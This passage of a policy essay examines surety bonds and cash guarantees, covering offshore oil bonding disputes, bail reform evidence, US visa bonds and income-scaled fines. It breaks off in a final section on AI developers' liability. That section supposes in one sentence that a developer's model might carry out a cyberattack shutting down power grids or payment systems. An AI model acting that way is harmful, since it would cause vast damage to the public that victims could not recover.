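The higher offshore demands also affected operators that already had bonds. In 2024, insurers that had issued bonds for W&T Offshore, an independent Houston oil and gas producer with interests in 52 Gulf fields, demanded $250 million in collateral beyond what it had already arranged, according to Pipeline & Gas Journal's *Texas Oil Company Challenges $250 Million Insurance Collateral Demand*, which links the dispute to the Bureau's rules. For comparison, W&T had $150.7 million in unrestricted cash in June 2026 (W&T Offshore, 2026). It did not have the cash to meet the demand, which would have come close to turning its surety bonds into cash bonds.

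W&T sued that August. In its amended complaint, it accuses five insurers of meeting in 2024 and agreeing to raise premiums and collateral together, Oil & Gas 360 reported. Two of the insurers, Endurance and Lexon, reply that the dispute is about a contract. They say the plain terms of the reimbursement agreement W&T signed entitle them to ask for collateral, according to The Texas Lawbook.

The allegation, if true, would undermine one of Boomhower's reasons for thinking the Texas bonds did not exclude responsible firms, which was that many insurers and banks competed to sell them. Offshore bonds are much larger. If the few companies willing to write them agreed on terms, the price an operator paid would no longer reflect its risk, and the bond would exclude firms for reasons unrelated to their conduct. But insurers could raise their demands at the same time without any agreement, because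 they all saw the same new rule and offshore bankruptcies.

Two other sureties settled. According to a company statement, *W&T Announces Settlement Agreement with Majority of Surety Providers*, they withdrew their demands for collateral and agreed not to raise premiums on existing bonds until the end of 2026. These two and another large surety that had made no such demands account for nearly 70% of W&T's bonds.

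Endurance and Lexon asked the court to order W&T to hand over the collateral before trial. In June 2025 a magistrate judge recommended refusing because the insurers had not shown that they would suffer irreparable harm, according to W&T Offshore's *W&T Announces Positive Court Finding Regarding Remaining Surety Provider Claims* (2025). Law360's case timeline for *W&T Offshore v. Endurance Assurance* records that a federal judge approved the recommendation on March 19, 2026, so W&T did not have to provide about $105 million. The ruling settled only what W&T must do while the case continues. In August the company said that, if it won, its own claims could reach hundreds of millions of dollars before tripling under antitrust law.

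In November 2026 another federal judge in Texas ordered an oil company and a related firm to post nearly $28 million in collateral with their surety and pay more than $375,000 in damages (Patti 2026, *Oil Co. Can't Avoid Order To Post $28M Collateral, Judge Says*). An operator that can afford a bond when it starts work may therefore need a large sum years later if its surety loses confidence in it. By then it may have little choice but to find the money, because it already has wells to plug and platforms to remove.

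## What bail and visa bonds show

Bail is the simplest kind of cash guarantee of good conduct. A defendant gives the court money, goes home until the trial, and gets the money back by appearing in court. Bail is better suited than oil drilling to testing deterrence because misconduct is more common. Texas had fewer than two blowouts a month, while about a quarter of the felony defendants whom US courts release before trial miss a court date (Helland and Tabarrok 2004, *The Fugitive*). A single large city therefore produces thousands of cases a year in which researchers can look for an effect of money on conduct.

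### Philadelphia stops asking for bail

In Philadelphia, a magistrate sets the terms of release in a video hearing that typically lasts a minute or two. The lightest is release on recognizance, where the defendant only promises to come back. The magistrate can also order supervision, such as weekly meetings with an officer, or set unsecured bail, which costs nothing at first but becomes a debt if the defendant misses court. With secured bail, the defendant must deposit 10% of the bail to leave jail. On bail of $3,750, the deposit is $375. In 2018, a defendant who met all the conditions got 70% of the deposit back, or about $262. One who missed court lost the deposit and owed the other $3,375.

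In February 2018, Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's new district attorney, announced that his prosecutors would stop asking for money bail when the main charge was one of 25 lesser offenses. These made up about two-thirds of the city's cases and included some felonies, such as burglary of an empty building. Magistrates could still set money bail.

Ouss and Stevenson (2022), in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?*, used court records of 22,589 cases from the six months before the announcement and the five months after. They compared the change for the 25 offenses with the change for all others, so that anything affecting the whole city would cancel out. They also checked that police and prosecutors had not begun making fewer arrests for the listed offenses or bringing heavier charges to get around the policy.

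| Outcome of the bail hearing | Share of eligible defendants before | Change due to the policy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 50.5% | +11 |
| Supervised release | 6.1% | −4.1 |
| Unsecured bail | 6.9% | −2.1 |
| Secured bail of up to $5,000 | 16.4% | −4.6 |
| Secured bail above $5,000 | 20.0% | −0.7 (could be chance) |
| Three or more nights in jail | 16.9% | +0.7 (could be chance) |

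Release on recognizance rose by 11 percentage points, or 22%, but the number of people held in jail did not fall. Most of those who benefited would have gone home anyway, by paying a deposit of $500 or less, accepting supervision or agreeing to unsecured bail. This made the policy a good experiment, because it removed the money at stake without changing who was free. Any change in conduct therefore had to come from defendants who would have been released either way.

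Before the policy, 25% of eligible defendants missed at least one court date and 17% faced new charges within six months. Ouss and Stevenson found no detectable rise in either.

The policy changed the terms for only about 11 in every 100 eligible defendants, so one extra missed date per 100 defendants would mean a rise of nine points among those 11. Ouss and Stevenson's basic estimate rules out only a rise of more than 8.8 points among the people affected, which leaves room for a sizable effect. When they also account for one magistrate responding far more strongly than the rest, the limit falls to 3.8 points for missed dates and 3 points for new charges. For the offenses where cash bail fell sharply and supervision did not change, they can rule out a rise of more than one or two points. Their central estimates are all slightly below zero, so defendants with no money at stake may have behaved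 a little better.

### Why the money made no difference

Ouss and Stevenson offer three explanations. Some defendants come to court because a court told them to. Others come because missing court is a crime that leads to an arrest warrant, and a judge may hold them without bail the next time. Like the firm that obeys a rule to protect a $5 million license, they would comply without a bond. A third group misses court without choosing to. Many defendants live with addiction, mental illness or extreme poverty and lose track of dates, and a deposit does little to change that. In a study that Ouss and Stevenson cite, making the court date easier to see on the citation cut missed dates by 13%, and text-message reminders cut them by 21%.

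The result is limited mainly because the sums were small and the charges less serious. Ouss and Stevenson reply that the sums were not small to these defendants, three-quarters of whom qualified for a public defender and half of whom lived in areas where the median income was below $30,000. But according to the theory of judgment-proof parties, a defendant who owns almost nothing may ignore a debt of $3,375 that he never expects to pay, in which case his real stake was the $262 he could get back. The city has at times hired collection agencies to pursue such debts, so he could not be sure of escaping it. Even so, the Philadelphia result is strong evidence about stakes of a few hundred dollars but weak evidence about stakes that would take most of what a person owns.

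Magistrates may also have dropped bail first for the people who needed it least. After the policy, they still set money bail for 30% of eligible defendants, who might miss court without it. Ouss and Stevenson tested this by comparing magistrates, whose rotating shifts give each a similar mix of defendants. The two most lenient magistrates had already released the easiest cases on recognizance, meaning without conditions, yet they raised their use of it by 6 to 11 percentage points. The strictest raised it by 30 points. Neither increase led to a detectable rise in misconduct. Among felony cases alone, recognizance rose by 17 points, to about double its earlier level, and misconduct again did not rise. These smaller groups give less precise estimates, and none of them includes the most serious charges.

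If the bail was unnecessary, magistrates must have had another reason to set it. Ouss and Stevenson suggest that they fear blame. When a man out on $1,000 bail drove into a parade in Wisconsin and killed six people, the court reassigned the official who had set his bail. Nobody identifies the defendant who would have come to court without paying. Regulators who set bonds for companies may face the same one-sided pressure, because people see an accident but don't notice when a careful firm never opens because of the bond.

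### Bond dealers

In most states, a defendant who cannot afford bail can go to a bond dealer, who gives the court a surety bond for the full amount in return for a fee, usually 10% to 20% of the bail. The dealer keeps the fee whether or not the client appears, so critics, including Supreme Court Justice William Douglas, argued that the client has no financial reason to return to court.

Helland and Tabarrok compared felony defendants released on different terms in the largest US counties between 1988 and 1996. They matched each defendant with one released on other terms who had a similar charge, record, age and sex, and so had been about as likely to get the same terms. *The link between bond forfeiture and pretrial release mechanism* (Clipper, Morris and Russell-Kaplan, 2017) used the same method on 29,416 people booked into the Dallas County, Texas, jail in 2008. The closest equivalent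 to release on recognizance in that study was release to the county's pretrial services office, which had too few staff to supervise anyone properly and rarely tried to collect the bond.

| Terms of release | Large US counties: missed dates compared with recognizance | Dallas: missed dates compared with nominal supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit of about 10% or less, paid to the court | 3.1 points fewer | Not studied |
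| Full bail in cash | 5.8 points fewer | 2 points fewer (could be chance) |
| Commercial bond | 7.3 points fewer | 12 to 15 points fewer |

Commercial bonds did best in both studies, although they put the least of the defendant's own money at risk. This is probably because the dealer stands to lose money and so works to get clients to court. If a client disappears, the dealer typically has 90 to 180 days to bring him back before the court takes the full bail. Dealers told researchers that they need 95% of their clients to appear just to break even. Dealers collect the names of a client's relatives and employers in advance, remind him of court dates, and sometimes make him check in. They can enter his home without a warrant and bring him back across state lines. They also ask relatives to co-sign, so his mother, for example, could lose her house if he runs.

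The clearest evidence that pursuit works comes from defendants who had already missed court. Among matched defendants, those on commercial bonds were 17 percentage points less likely to still be missing a year later than those released on recognizance, and 26 points less likely than those who had paid cash. Cash bail did worst, with 40% of those who missed court still missing after a year. Helland and Tabarrok suggest that someone who gives up a large deposit to run does not intend to be caught.

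The evidence is less clear on whether a defendant's own money makes him appear. Someone who pays full bail in cash has the most to lose, but only the police pursuing him. In the national data, such defendants missed fewer court dates than those released on recognizance, and almost as few as those on commercial bonds. In Dallas, they missed barely fewer than defendants who had paid nothing. Dallas may be the better guide here because the comparison stays within one court system, while Helland and Tabarrok could match defendants from counties with different practices. But the Dallas data count a missed date only when the court begins to forfeit the bond or marks it insufficient, and judges differ in how quickly they do so.

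Matching can also miss what judges and dealers know. A dealer may turn a client down because he seems evasive or because no relative will co-sign, and court records contain neither fact. Suppose 100 defendants look the same in those records, but 20 have nobody who will co-sign. Those 20 miss court 70% of the time and the other 80 miss it 20% of the time, so the whole group misses it 30% of the time. If a dealer takes only the 80 with co-signers, his clients miss court 10 percentage points less often than the whole group. That equals the gap in Dallas between cash and commercial bonds, but here the dealer has only sorted defendants by risk, without changing anyone's conduct.

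Clipper and colleagues calculated that a hidden variable would have to shift the odds by a factor of about 1.8 to explain their result for commercial versus cash bonds. They regard this as fairly reassuring, but a bond dealer's insistence on co-signers could plausibly have an effect that large.

Helland and Tabarrok looked for hidden differences between defendants released on different terms. These defendants had similar rates of arrest for new crimes, which suggests that dealers were not simply picking the most law-abiding. Judges also reserve recognizance for the defendants they trust most, so dealers' clients should if anything be the worse risks. Helland and Tabarrok then compared people who had been released on recognizance and were later arrested again. Of those released on recognizance a second time, 8% became fugitives, compared with two of the 134 released on a commercial bond. Dealers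 still chose those 134 people, however, so this test doesn't entirely rule out hidden differences.

Pursuit can reduce missed court dates even before a client runs. A Dallas bail bond dealer who thinks a client is becoming unreliable can ask the court for a warrant and have him back in jail before he misses a court date. An insurer that cancels a careless client's policy has a similar effect.

### Illinois abolishes cash bail

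Illinois banned commercial bail long ago and used deposits of up to 10% of the bail amount instead. It had no bondsmen to pursue defendants who fled, so when it abolished cash bail in September 2023, it removed defendants' financial stake without changing who pursued them. The law, the Pretrial Fairness Act, also restricted jail before trial (Griffin 2024, *The PFA at One Year*). Judges now decide whom to hold by assessing risk, and the defendants they release pay nothing.

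Researchers at Loyola University Chicago are evaluating the law. In its first year, the share of defendants who missed court fell from 25.1%, but it rose from 28.1% to 31% for felonies that no longer allow detention, the Daily Herald reported. David Olson, one of the researchers, called these changes minimal. Reported crime was 11% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, but crime was falling across the country, and the researchers do not attribute the drop to the law. Hancock reported in *A year after end of cash bail* that jail populations fell less than many people had predicted.

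Later figures are more mixed. The average population of Cook County Jail, in Chicago, fell by about 14% at first but has since passed its earlier level, according to The Chicago Reporter's *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* (2026). In April 2026 the Loyola team presented preliminary findings that McLean County, in central Illinois, holds defendants at a higher rate than most of the state's counties (WGLT, 2026). Ending the sorting by capital has not always reduced the number of people in jail, because judges can hold people for other reasons.

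Illinois is weaker evidence on deterrence than Philadelphia, because the law changed who was released as well as what they stood to lose, and no part of the state kept the old system for comparison. An earlier reform in Cook County, which told judges to set bail that defendants could afford, illustrates the first problem. The share of felony defendants who were released rose from 77% to 81%, and the share of those released who missed court rose from 17% to 20%, according to the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Loyola study confirms that bail reforms increase equal justice*. New crime among those released did not change.

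Some of the rise in missed court dates probably came from people who would have been released either way and now had less to lose, not just from the extra people released. 17% of 77 is about 13 people and 20% of 81 is about 16, so if the original 77 had behaved as before, three of the four extra people would have had to miss court. Even the riskiest group in Helland and Tabarrok's data, defendants whom judges had to release to relieve overcrowded jails, missed court only 45% of the time. The percentages are rounded and other things may have changed, but a small deterrent effect of money among felony defendants fits these figures better than none.

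### Visa bonds

Visa bonds put far more money at stake than Philadelphia's deposits did. In August 2025, the State Department began a pilot program that required some applicants for business and tourist visas to post a bond of up to $15,000. The program became permanent on August 3, 2026. Under the final rule (Federal Register, 2026), officers normally set the bond at $15,000, but they can lower it to $10,000 for someone who could not pay that much or raise it to $20,000 if they doubt that $15,000 is enough to make the person return home. Applicants pay the whole sum in advance and get it back without interest if they leave on time. They lose all of it if they overstay, break the terms of the visa or apply for asylum.

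In theory, visa bonds are well suited to deterrence. The US government can rarely collect a fine from someone whose savings are abroad, but a bond puts some of that money at risk. For some visitors, though, the bond may work more like a price for overstaying. Someone who can earn $2,000 a month more in the United States than at home makes up for a lost $15,000 bond in less than eight months.

The State Department reported in March 2026 that 97% of nearly 1,000 bonded travelers had left on time, and compared this with 44,000 earlier overstays. Using later figures, the final rule counts 45,488 overstays from the 50 covered countries in the 2024 fiscal year and fewer than 50 in the first ten months of the pilot. It concludes that the bonds "proved to be an effective tool for reducing overstays."

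These numbers are not directly comparable. The 2024 figure covers a full year and all 50 countries. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, only six countries were in the program by the end of October 2025. Another 32 joined in January 2026, and the State Department added the last 12 in March. For 44 of the 50 countries, bonds were therefore in effect for at most about five and a half of the ten months. Some bonded travelers had also not yet reached the end of their permitted stay, so they could not have overstayed.

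Visa issuance in the covered countries also fell by 83% from the same ten months a year earlier, according to the final rule. An equal percentage drop in visitors would have cut overstays from 45,488 to about 7,700 a year even if visitors had behaved exactly as before.

The 2024 figure also seems to count a much larger group of people. About 20,000 applications required a bond, and applicants paid it in close to half of them. If those roughly 10,000 visas were the 17% that remained, officers had issued about 59,000 in the same months a year earlier. The 45,488 overstays would then mean three in four visitors overstayed, which is not believable. Many of the 2024 visitors must have traveled on visas from earlier years, which never required a bond.

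The 97% avoids some of these problems because it is a rate, but it still needs a comparison. In 2019, 2.06% of visitors from countries outside the visa waiver program overstayed, so about 98% left on time without any bond. The covered countries generally had higher overstay rates, which is one reason they are on the list. But visitors from those countries who have $15,000 to spare may have been likely to go home anyway.

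Suppose that 10% of the 20,000 applicants would have overstayed without a bond, a rate about five times the 2019 average. Half of the applicants paid, and 97% of those who paid left on time. The table shows three ways this could have happened.

| Explanation | Payers who would have overstayed without a bond | Non-payers who would have overstayed without a bond | Payers who overstayed anyway | Overstays that the bond deterred |
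|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence only | 1,000 of 10,000 | 1,000 of 10,000 | 300 | 700 |
| Some of each | 650 of 10,000 | 1,350 of 10,000 | 300 | 350 |
| Sorting only | 300 of 10,000 | 1,700 of 10,000 | 300 | 0 |

The State Department would see 97% in every row. A better record among the people who paid would not show whether the bond deterred anyone either. If only 50 of them had overstayed, the bond could have deterred 950 people or none.

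Even in the last row, which most favors the idea that the bond screened out bad risks, 8,300 of the 10,000 people who did not pay would have gone home on time. That is almost five for every overstay that their absence prevented. All 10,000 had persuaded an officer that they otherwise qualified for a visa, much as most of the Texas operators had passed the state's test of good conduct before they had to obtain a bond.

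Not everyone who declined to pay lacked the money. Some may have decided the trip was not worth the trouble, or planned to overstay. The rule says only that some applicants "appear to self-select by not paying a bond." Most of the fall in visas happened before applicants had to decide whether to pay. If visas fell from 100 to 17 and half of the applicants who had to post a bond did so, only 34 people faced that decision. The other 66 never applied or failed on other grounds. Travel bans also limited visas for some covered countries, including Senegal and Ivory Coast, so the bond does not explain the whole fall.

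Critics say the program is too harsh on people from poor countries who want to visit family, study or do business (Lee, 2026, *U.S. will make visa bond program permanent, affecting mostly African countries*). Its supporters can point to the cost of removing someone who overstays, which the government puts at about $18,000. Preventing the 1,700 overstays in the last row would save about $31 million, if the government would otherwise have found and removed all of those people. But the program would also prevent 8,300 trips by people who would have gone home.

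The pilot also imposed conditions besides the bond. The National Law Review's *State Department Makes Visa Bond Pilot Program Permanent* (2026) reports that bonded travelers could enter only once, had to use certain airports, and could stay for no more than 30 days instead of the usual 180. Limiting travelers to a few airports makes departures easier to record, and the government counts a visitor as an overstay when it has no record of a departure. The permanent program has relaxed all three conditions, so its results may differ from the pilot's even if the bond has the same effect.

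The State Department could separate deterrence from sorting by refunding the bond to a random group of applicants after they paid but before they traveled. Everyone in that group would have shown they were willing and able to pay, but none would still have money at stake. In the table, 10% of them would overstay if the bond works only by deterrence, and 3% if it works only by sorting. Philadelphia's reform came close to this experiment, because most of the people it helped would have met the old terms and gone home anyway. They appeared in court as often as before.

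## Ways to fit a surety to unequal means

A surety of the same size for everyone can be too small to deter a rich firm and too large for a poor one to post. Suppose a regulator demands a $1 million cash bond from firms worth $2 million, $50 million and $100 billion. Each could gain 0.4% of its worth by breaking a rule, and the regulator catches one violation in four.

| Firm's worth | Share of its worth in a $1 million bond | Gain from breaking the rule | Expected loss of the bond | Bond at which it breaks even |
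|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 50% | $8,000 | $250,000 | $32,000 |
| $50 million | 2% | $200,000 | $250,000 | $800,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.001% | $400 million | $250,000 | $1.6 billion |

The smallest firm must post half of what it owns, even though a bond of just over $32,000 would deter it. The bond has little effect on the largest firm, which makes an average net gain of almost $400 million by breaking the rule.

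Whether a bond deters a firm depends on what the firm would gain from misconduct as well as on the share of its wealth at stake. If breaking the rule were worth $200,000 to each of the three firms, the $1 million bond would deter all of them. A uniform bond is too small for a rich firm mainly when larger firms gain more from misconduct, for example by breaking the same rule at a thousand sites.

### Charging by the size of the hazard

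The simplest change is to set the bond by how much damage the firm could leave behind. In the earlier Wyoming example, an operator with five wells and another with 1,000 each provided a $500,000 guarantee, the 2024 minimum. At the average federal cleanup cost of $71,000 a well, the small operator would post $355,000 and the large one $71 million, 142 times the minimum.

Blanket bonds have the opposite effect. The average nationwide bond covered 295 wells at $671 each, according to 2024 federal figures cited by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a campaign group. In one case Davis describes, Emerald Restoration and Production Company went bankrupt in 2001 with 120 wells to clean up and a $125,000 bond, and by 2012 the cleanup had used more than $2 million of public money.

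Davis does see one argument for a blanket bond when the operator is small. An operator with a single $60,000 bond on four wells could lose all of it through an accident at any one of them. With four separate $15,000 bonds, an accident at one well would put only $15,000 at stake.

Adjusting the bond amount for each well's risk is harder. Deep wells are under higher pressure, but shallow wells are fractured closer to groundwater, so Davis doubts that depth is a good guide to risk. He also warns that where officials negotiate bonds well by well, firms spend money on bargaining. He prefers a simple rule that is easy to administer.

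The Bureau of Land Management relies on reviews instead. It tells state offices to review every bond at least once every five years, and to demand a bond for the full cleanup cost from any operator with more than half of its wells idle. The Bureau can refuse new leases to an operator that doesn't comply. But by the time most of its wells are idle, an operator has little income to pay for a bigger bond and probably little interest in new leases.

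Charging by hazard also doesn't help a firm whose hazard is large compared with its wealth. The small Wyoming operator has $600,000, and even the lower bond could tie up more than half of that.

### Charging by means

The alternative is to set the sum as a share of the firm's revenue or wealth. In the table, a bond slightly above 1.6% of each firm's worth would deter all three without tying up more than a small part of what any of them owns.

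The economics of fines only partly supports this idea. According to a well-known argument, a fine should take everything an offender has, because a very high fine lets the state save money by catching fewer people. *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) shows that this argument fails when wealth varies. The best fine is then generally below the wealth of the richest people, and may be below that of most people.

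Suppose an act does $10,000 of harm, and some people own $1 million and others $20,000. A $1 million fine with a 1% chance of detection gives the rich an expected loss of $10,000, but the poor an expected loss of only $200, because they can pay at most $20,000. To deter the poor, the state has to raise the chance of detection to 50%. If it kept the $1 million fine, the rich would then face an expected loss of $500,000, which would deter them even when the act was worth far more than the harm. At that detection rate, a $20,000 fine gives both groups an expected loss of $10,000, equal to the harm.

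If the state can charge each group a different sum, the rich should pay more. Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, reach this result for two groups that differ only in wealth. One reason is that a poor person can't pay more than he has, while a richer one can pay enough to make up for the chance of escaping detection.

Finland has scaled fines to income since 1921. A driver who exceeds the speed limit by up to 20 km/h pays a fixed fine of at most €200. Above that, the police charge a number of "day-fines", usually 10 to 12 just past the threshold. The value of one day-fine in euros is

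(*Y* − 255) ÷ 60 − 3*D*,

where *Y* is the driver's monthly income after tax and *D* is the number of dependents. A driver with €4,745 a month and no dependents pays about €75 for each day-fine, or about €750 for ten. The minimum is €200, and there is no maximum. In 2019 the police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen €120,680.

The threshold gives drivers, especially rich ones, a strong reason to stay just below it. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, found no sign that they do. He also compared drivers caught by cameras just above the threshold with those caught just below it. Drivers just above it paid about €200 more on average and were about 15% less likely to commit another traffic offense in the next six months. After a year the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

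| Income group | Monthly income | Extra fine at the threshold | Change in reoffending within six months, in percentage points | Share of monthly income taken by the fine | Share taken by an equally effective flat fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | €1,011 | €52 | +0.1 (could be chance) | 25% | 41% |
| Second | €1,951 | €103 | −2.4 (could be chance) | 16% | 21% |
| Third | €2,625 | €187 | −2.8 (could be chance) | 15% | 16% |
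| Richest quarter | €4,745 | €499 | −4.5 | 15% | 9% |

The richest quarter responded most, but it also faced by far the largest increase. For each extra €100, reoffending fell by about 2.3 points in the second quarter and 0.9 in the richest. These effects are roughly in inverse proportion to income, as the argument for scaling implies, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

Kaila thinks drivers ignore the threshold because they don't understand the schedule and learn about it only when they are fined. In Germany, where the schedule is simple and the same for everyone, an earlier study found that drivers slow down to stay below the thresholds. A bond has an advantage here because a firm that has posted one knows exactly how much it can lose.

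Raising a flat fine also makes people less likely to pay it. Traxler and Dušek (2023) found in *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues* that a 10% higher speeding fine lowered the share of drivers who paid on time by 1.2 percentage points. A bond has to be paid up front, so people who can't pay are shut out instead of falling into debt.

Scaling a surety to means works only if officials can find out what people own. *Optimal Fines and Auditing When Wealth is Costly to Observe* (Polinsky 2006) derives the best penalty for lying about wealth, which equals the fine divided by the chance of an audit. If the fine is $10,000 and the state audits one claim in five, the penalty should be $50,000. Unless the state audits everyone, some people who could pay will still claim to be poor. Firms can also make themselves look poorer by moving risky work into a small subsidiary, as the New York taxi fleets did,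 so a regulator would have to count the wealth of the whole group.

The richest firm in the example may not need a scaled bond. It will still have its money at judgment, so a $1.6 billion fine would deter it as well as a $1.6 billion bond, without tying up capital. The penalty still has to grow with the firm, and the law must allow one that large.

### Penalties follow means, cover follows harm

Scaling by means suits a penalty for deliberate breach. The penalty is meant to cancel the gain from the breach, so if the gain grows with the firm, the penalty must too. Setting it too high does limited harm as long as officials can tell a deliberate breach from an honest mistake, because a firm can then avoid the penalty by obeying the rule.

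Cover for accidental harm has a different purpose, which is to compensate victims. Suppose an accident at any of the three firms would cause $10 million of damage. Cover of 1.6% of each firm's worth would give the smallest firm's victims $32,000, about 0.3% of their losses, while the largest firm would guarantee 160 times the damage. The victims lose the same amount whoever injures them, so the cover should be $10 million for all three firms. The smallest firm could provide that only through insurance. If the chance of an accident were 0.1% a year, the insurance would cost about $10,000 a year before the insurer's expenses.

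Finnish evidence fits this division. In *Income-Based Fines*, Payne and Kaila tested four reasons for the Finnish system. They found that the harm from extra speeding falls as the driver's income rises, so harm can't justify charging the rich more. Redistribution can't justify it either. But people in their survey were willing, on average, to give up €144 million of government revenue to have income-based fines. This support did not depend on how steeply the fines rose or on how drivers responded. Payne and Kaila conclude that fines should depend on income to some extent, but need not be as extreme as Finland's.

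A regulator can combine a deposit with insurance. The smallest firm could post about $35,000, which it would forfeit for deliberate violations, and buy a $10 million policy for accidents. It would then face a real penalty, and accident victims would be covered, without the firm having to lock up half its worth.

### Premiums and instalments

Under either approach, a firm that can't deposit the whole sum can pay a surety company to guarantee it. Davis notes that surety companies typically charge less to producers with good environmental records. On a $1 million bond, a rate of 1% costs $10,000 a year and 10% costs $100,000, so the $2 million firm would pay 0.5% or 5% of its worth each year. A careful firm with little capital can then stay in business and has a reason to remain careful.

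Basing premiums on a firm's record works poorly when the firm is new or can close. A new firm has no record, so the surety company has little to judge except the firm's balance sheet. After a severe accident, a firm may close instead of paying the higher premium. Davis argues that insurers expect this and charge every producer more to make up for it. The owners of a closed firm may also start again under a new name, so a record should follow the owners as well as the company.

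Instalments help a firm that expects to earn money but doesn't have it yet. If the regulator collects the $1 million in ten yearly payments of $100,000, the first payment already exceeds the $32,000 needed to deter the smallest firm. The $50 million firm, which breaks even at $800,000, would not have enough at stake until its ninth payment. During those years, the money collected would also be too little to pay for an accident. Instalments therefore suit small firms and hazards that build slowly, such as a landfill that fills over decades, better than accidents that could happen in the first month.

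Governments can also postpone the payments. The 2024 federal rule gave oil and gas operators time to move to the $500,000 statewide bond. In *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*, the Bureau of Land Management announced an extra year, until June 22, 2027, while it considers further deregulation. The Bureau's 2026 proposal would remove the phase-in because it would drop the higher minimum.

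### Sharing the guarantee

Small firms can jointly guarantee one another's conduct. Suppose ten firms each promise $100,000 toward a $1 million guarantee. If one breaks the rules, it loses only $100,000, but the other nine lose $900,000 between them, so they have a reason to check its work and keep reckless firms out. Like relatives who co-sign a bail bond, they may know things that an official doesn't. If 1,000 firms shared the same guarantee, each would lose only $1,000 and few would bother to check. Members may also be competitors who want to keep a newcomer out however careful it is.

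A compulsory fund has many members, who usually don't check on one another. After the Exxon Valdez spill of 1989, Congress financed an oil spill fund with a tax on oil (8 cents a barrel in 2012). The fund gives nothing back to companies that avoid spills and helps pay for damage caused by those that don't, so Davis concludes that it weakens the incentive to be careful.

Queensland, Australia, charges its mines according to risk. Under changes that took effect in October 2025, a site with an estimated cleanup cost of at least A$10 million is assessed every year, according to Queensland Treasury's *Financial provisioning scheme*. A site with "moderate" risk contributes 2.25% of its cleanup cost to a shared fund, and one with "moderate-high" risk contributes 6.5%. On a cleanup cost of A$20 million, those contributions are A$450,000 and A$1.3 million, so a site saves A$850,000 by staying in the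 lower category. The state can demand a full surety from sites it considers too risky for the fund. It also limits the fund's exposure to any one company to A$600 million of cleanup costs, or A$450 million if the company's credit rating is below BBB+.

The scheme gives the least relief to the smallest operators. Sites below A$10 million must provide a surety for the whole cost, though many of those above A$100,000 can ask for an assessment instead. When the threshold was A$100,000, only 388 of 4,984 sites and small mining permits were large enough for the assessment, and the other 92% had to post the full amount, according to Queensland Treasury's *Financial Provisioning Scheme 2022-23 Annual Report*. This protects the fund from firms that are likely to fail, but it offers pooling mainly to the firms that need it least. A company that moves into a higher risk category can also ask for a year's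 delay before providing a surety, which may keep it solvent but leaves the fund exposed while the company weakens.

The government can also guarantee part of a surety company's losses. If it covers 80% of a $1 million bond, the company risks only $200,000 and can accept a client with less collateral, but it also has only a fifth of the incentive to monitor that client. If the bond is payable to the same government, the government collects $1 million after a breach and pays back $800,000, leaving it with only $200,000 of protection. A public guarantee makes more sense when the bond protects someone else, such as the neighbors of a chemical plant. Paying part of a small firm's premium would be safer, since the surety company would still bear the whole loss.

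### Exemptions

Exempting firms with good records from posting a bond spares careful firms the cost, but it also removes the guarantee from firms that may behave differently as they run out of money. Texas did this with its "Good Guy Fee", and many wells still ended up without an owner. Lowering the bond for a good record, instead of waiving it, leaves the firm with money to lose.

Exempting small firms is worse, because they are the most likely to be judgment-proof. It also rewards firms for staying small or splitting up. If the law exempted operators with fewer than ten wells, the owner of 45 wells could form five companies with nine wells each and post no surety.

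### Fairness and competition

A surety set without regard to means can be unjust to a careful person with little money. An owner who has never had a spill may have to close while a careless but wealthy rival stays open. Shavell counts the lost value of her work as a cost of an asset requirement, but the requirement is also arguably unfair, because it depends on her wealth rather than her conduct. Small businesses make up most of the operators in US offshore waters, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Interior proposes rollback of Biden-era offshore financial assurance rule* (2026), so a demanding rule there affects most operators.

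The reply is that if an operator can't pay for the cleanup, someone else has to. Under the Bureau's proposed $25,000 minimum, an operator who walked away from five average wells would leave the public with up to $330,000 of the cleanup cost. WORC, a network of rural campaign groups, argues in *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision* that companies forfeited the old bonds because losing them cost so much less than cleaning up. Letting firms operate without cover therefore makes taxpayers and neighbors insure them for free. Those neighbors may be no richer than the operator, and they didn't agree to this.

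This reply justifies requiring cover, but not a flat sum unrelated to the harm. It is weakest against an owner who would pay for her own cleanup, because excluding her saves the public nothing. She has a good claim to a cheaper way of showing that she would pay, such as instalments or a premium that reflects her record.

High sureties can also protect established firms from competition, as North Dakota's tighter rules may have done. Davis estimates that a $1 billion bond would exclude all small and medium-sized gas producers, and having fewer competitors can raise prices. But Davis argues that some consolidation is efficient, because small firms can't bear the liabilities of the work.

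Weak sureties distort competition too. If two operators expect the same revenue from a lease, one that intends to abandon the well can outbid one that intends to plug it by up to $71,000, less the bond it would forfeit. The careful firm loses the lease whether it is large or small.

A flat bond costs large firms less per well, which gives them a further advantage. A charge for each well would remove that advantage. If a government still wants more small operators than would survive a per-well charge, it can pay part of their premiums from its budget. Voters can see that cost, and an operator receives the same help whether or not it cleans up. A low bond is a hidden subsidy worth as much as $330,000 to an operator who plugs none of its five wells and nothing to one who plugs them all.

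## What AI developers could pay, and for which harms

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, CSIS reports. That is about eight days of revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. If one of its models carried out a cyberattack that shut down power grids or payment systems, the damage could exceed the company's total assets. A developer can therefore be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages) for some harms even if it can easily pay for others.

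### Three kinds of harm

Ordinary claims are lawsuits over matters such as copyright, leaked data or bad advice. The amounts range from 812 Canadian dollars, which a wrong chatbot answer cost Air Canada, to Anthropic's settlement. Customers can often recover little because of their contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, according to CSIS, so a firm that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million through a model's mistake could recover at most $200,000. Copyright claims are an exception, since the main developers promise to cover their customers. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit. People who have no contract with the developer can sue for their whole loss.

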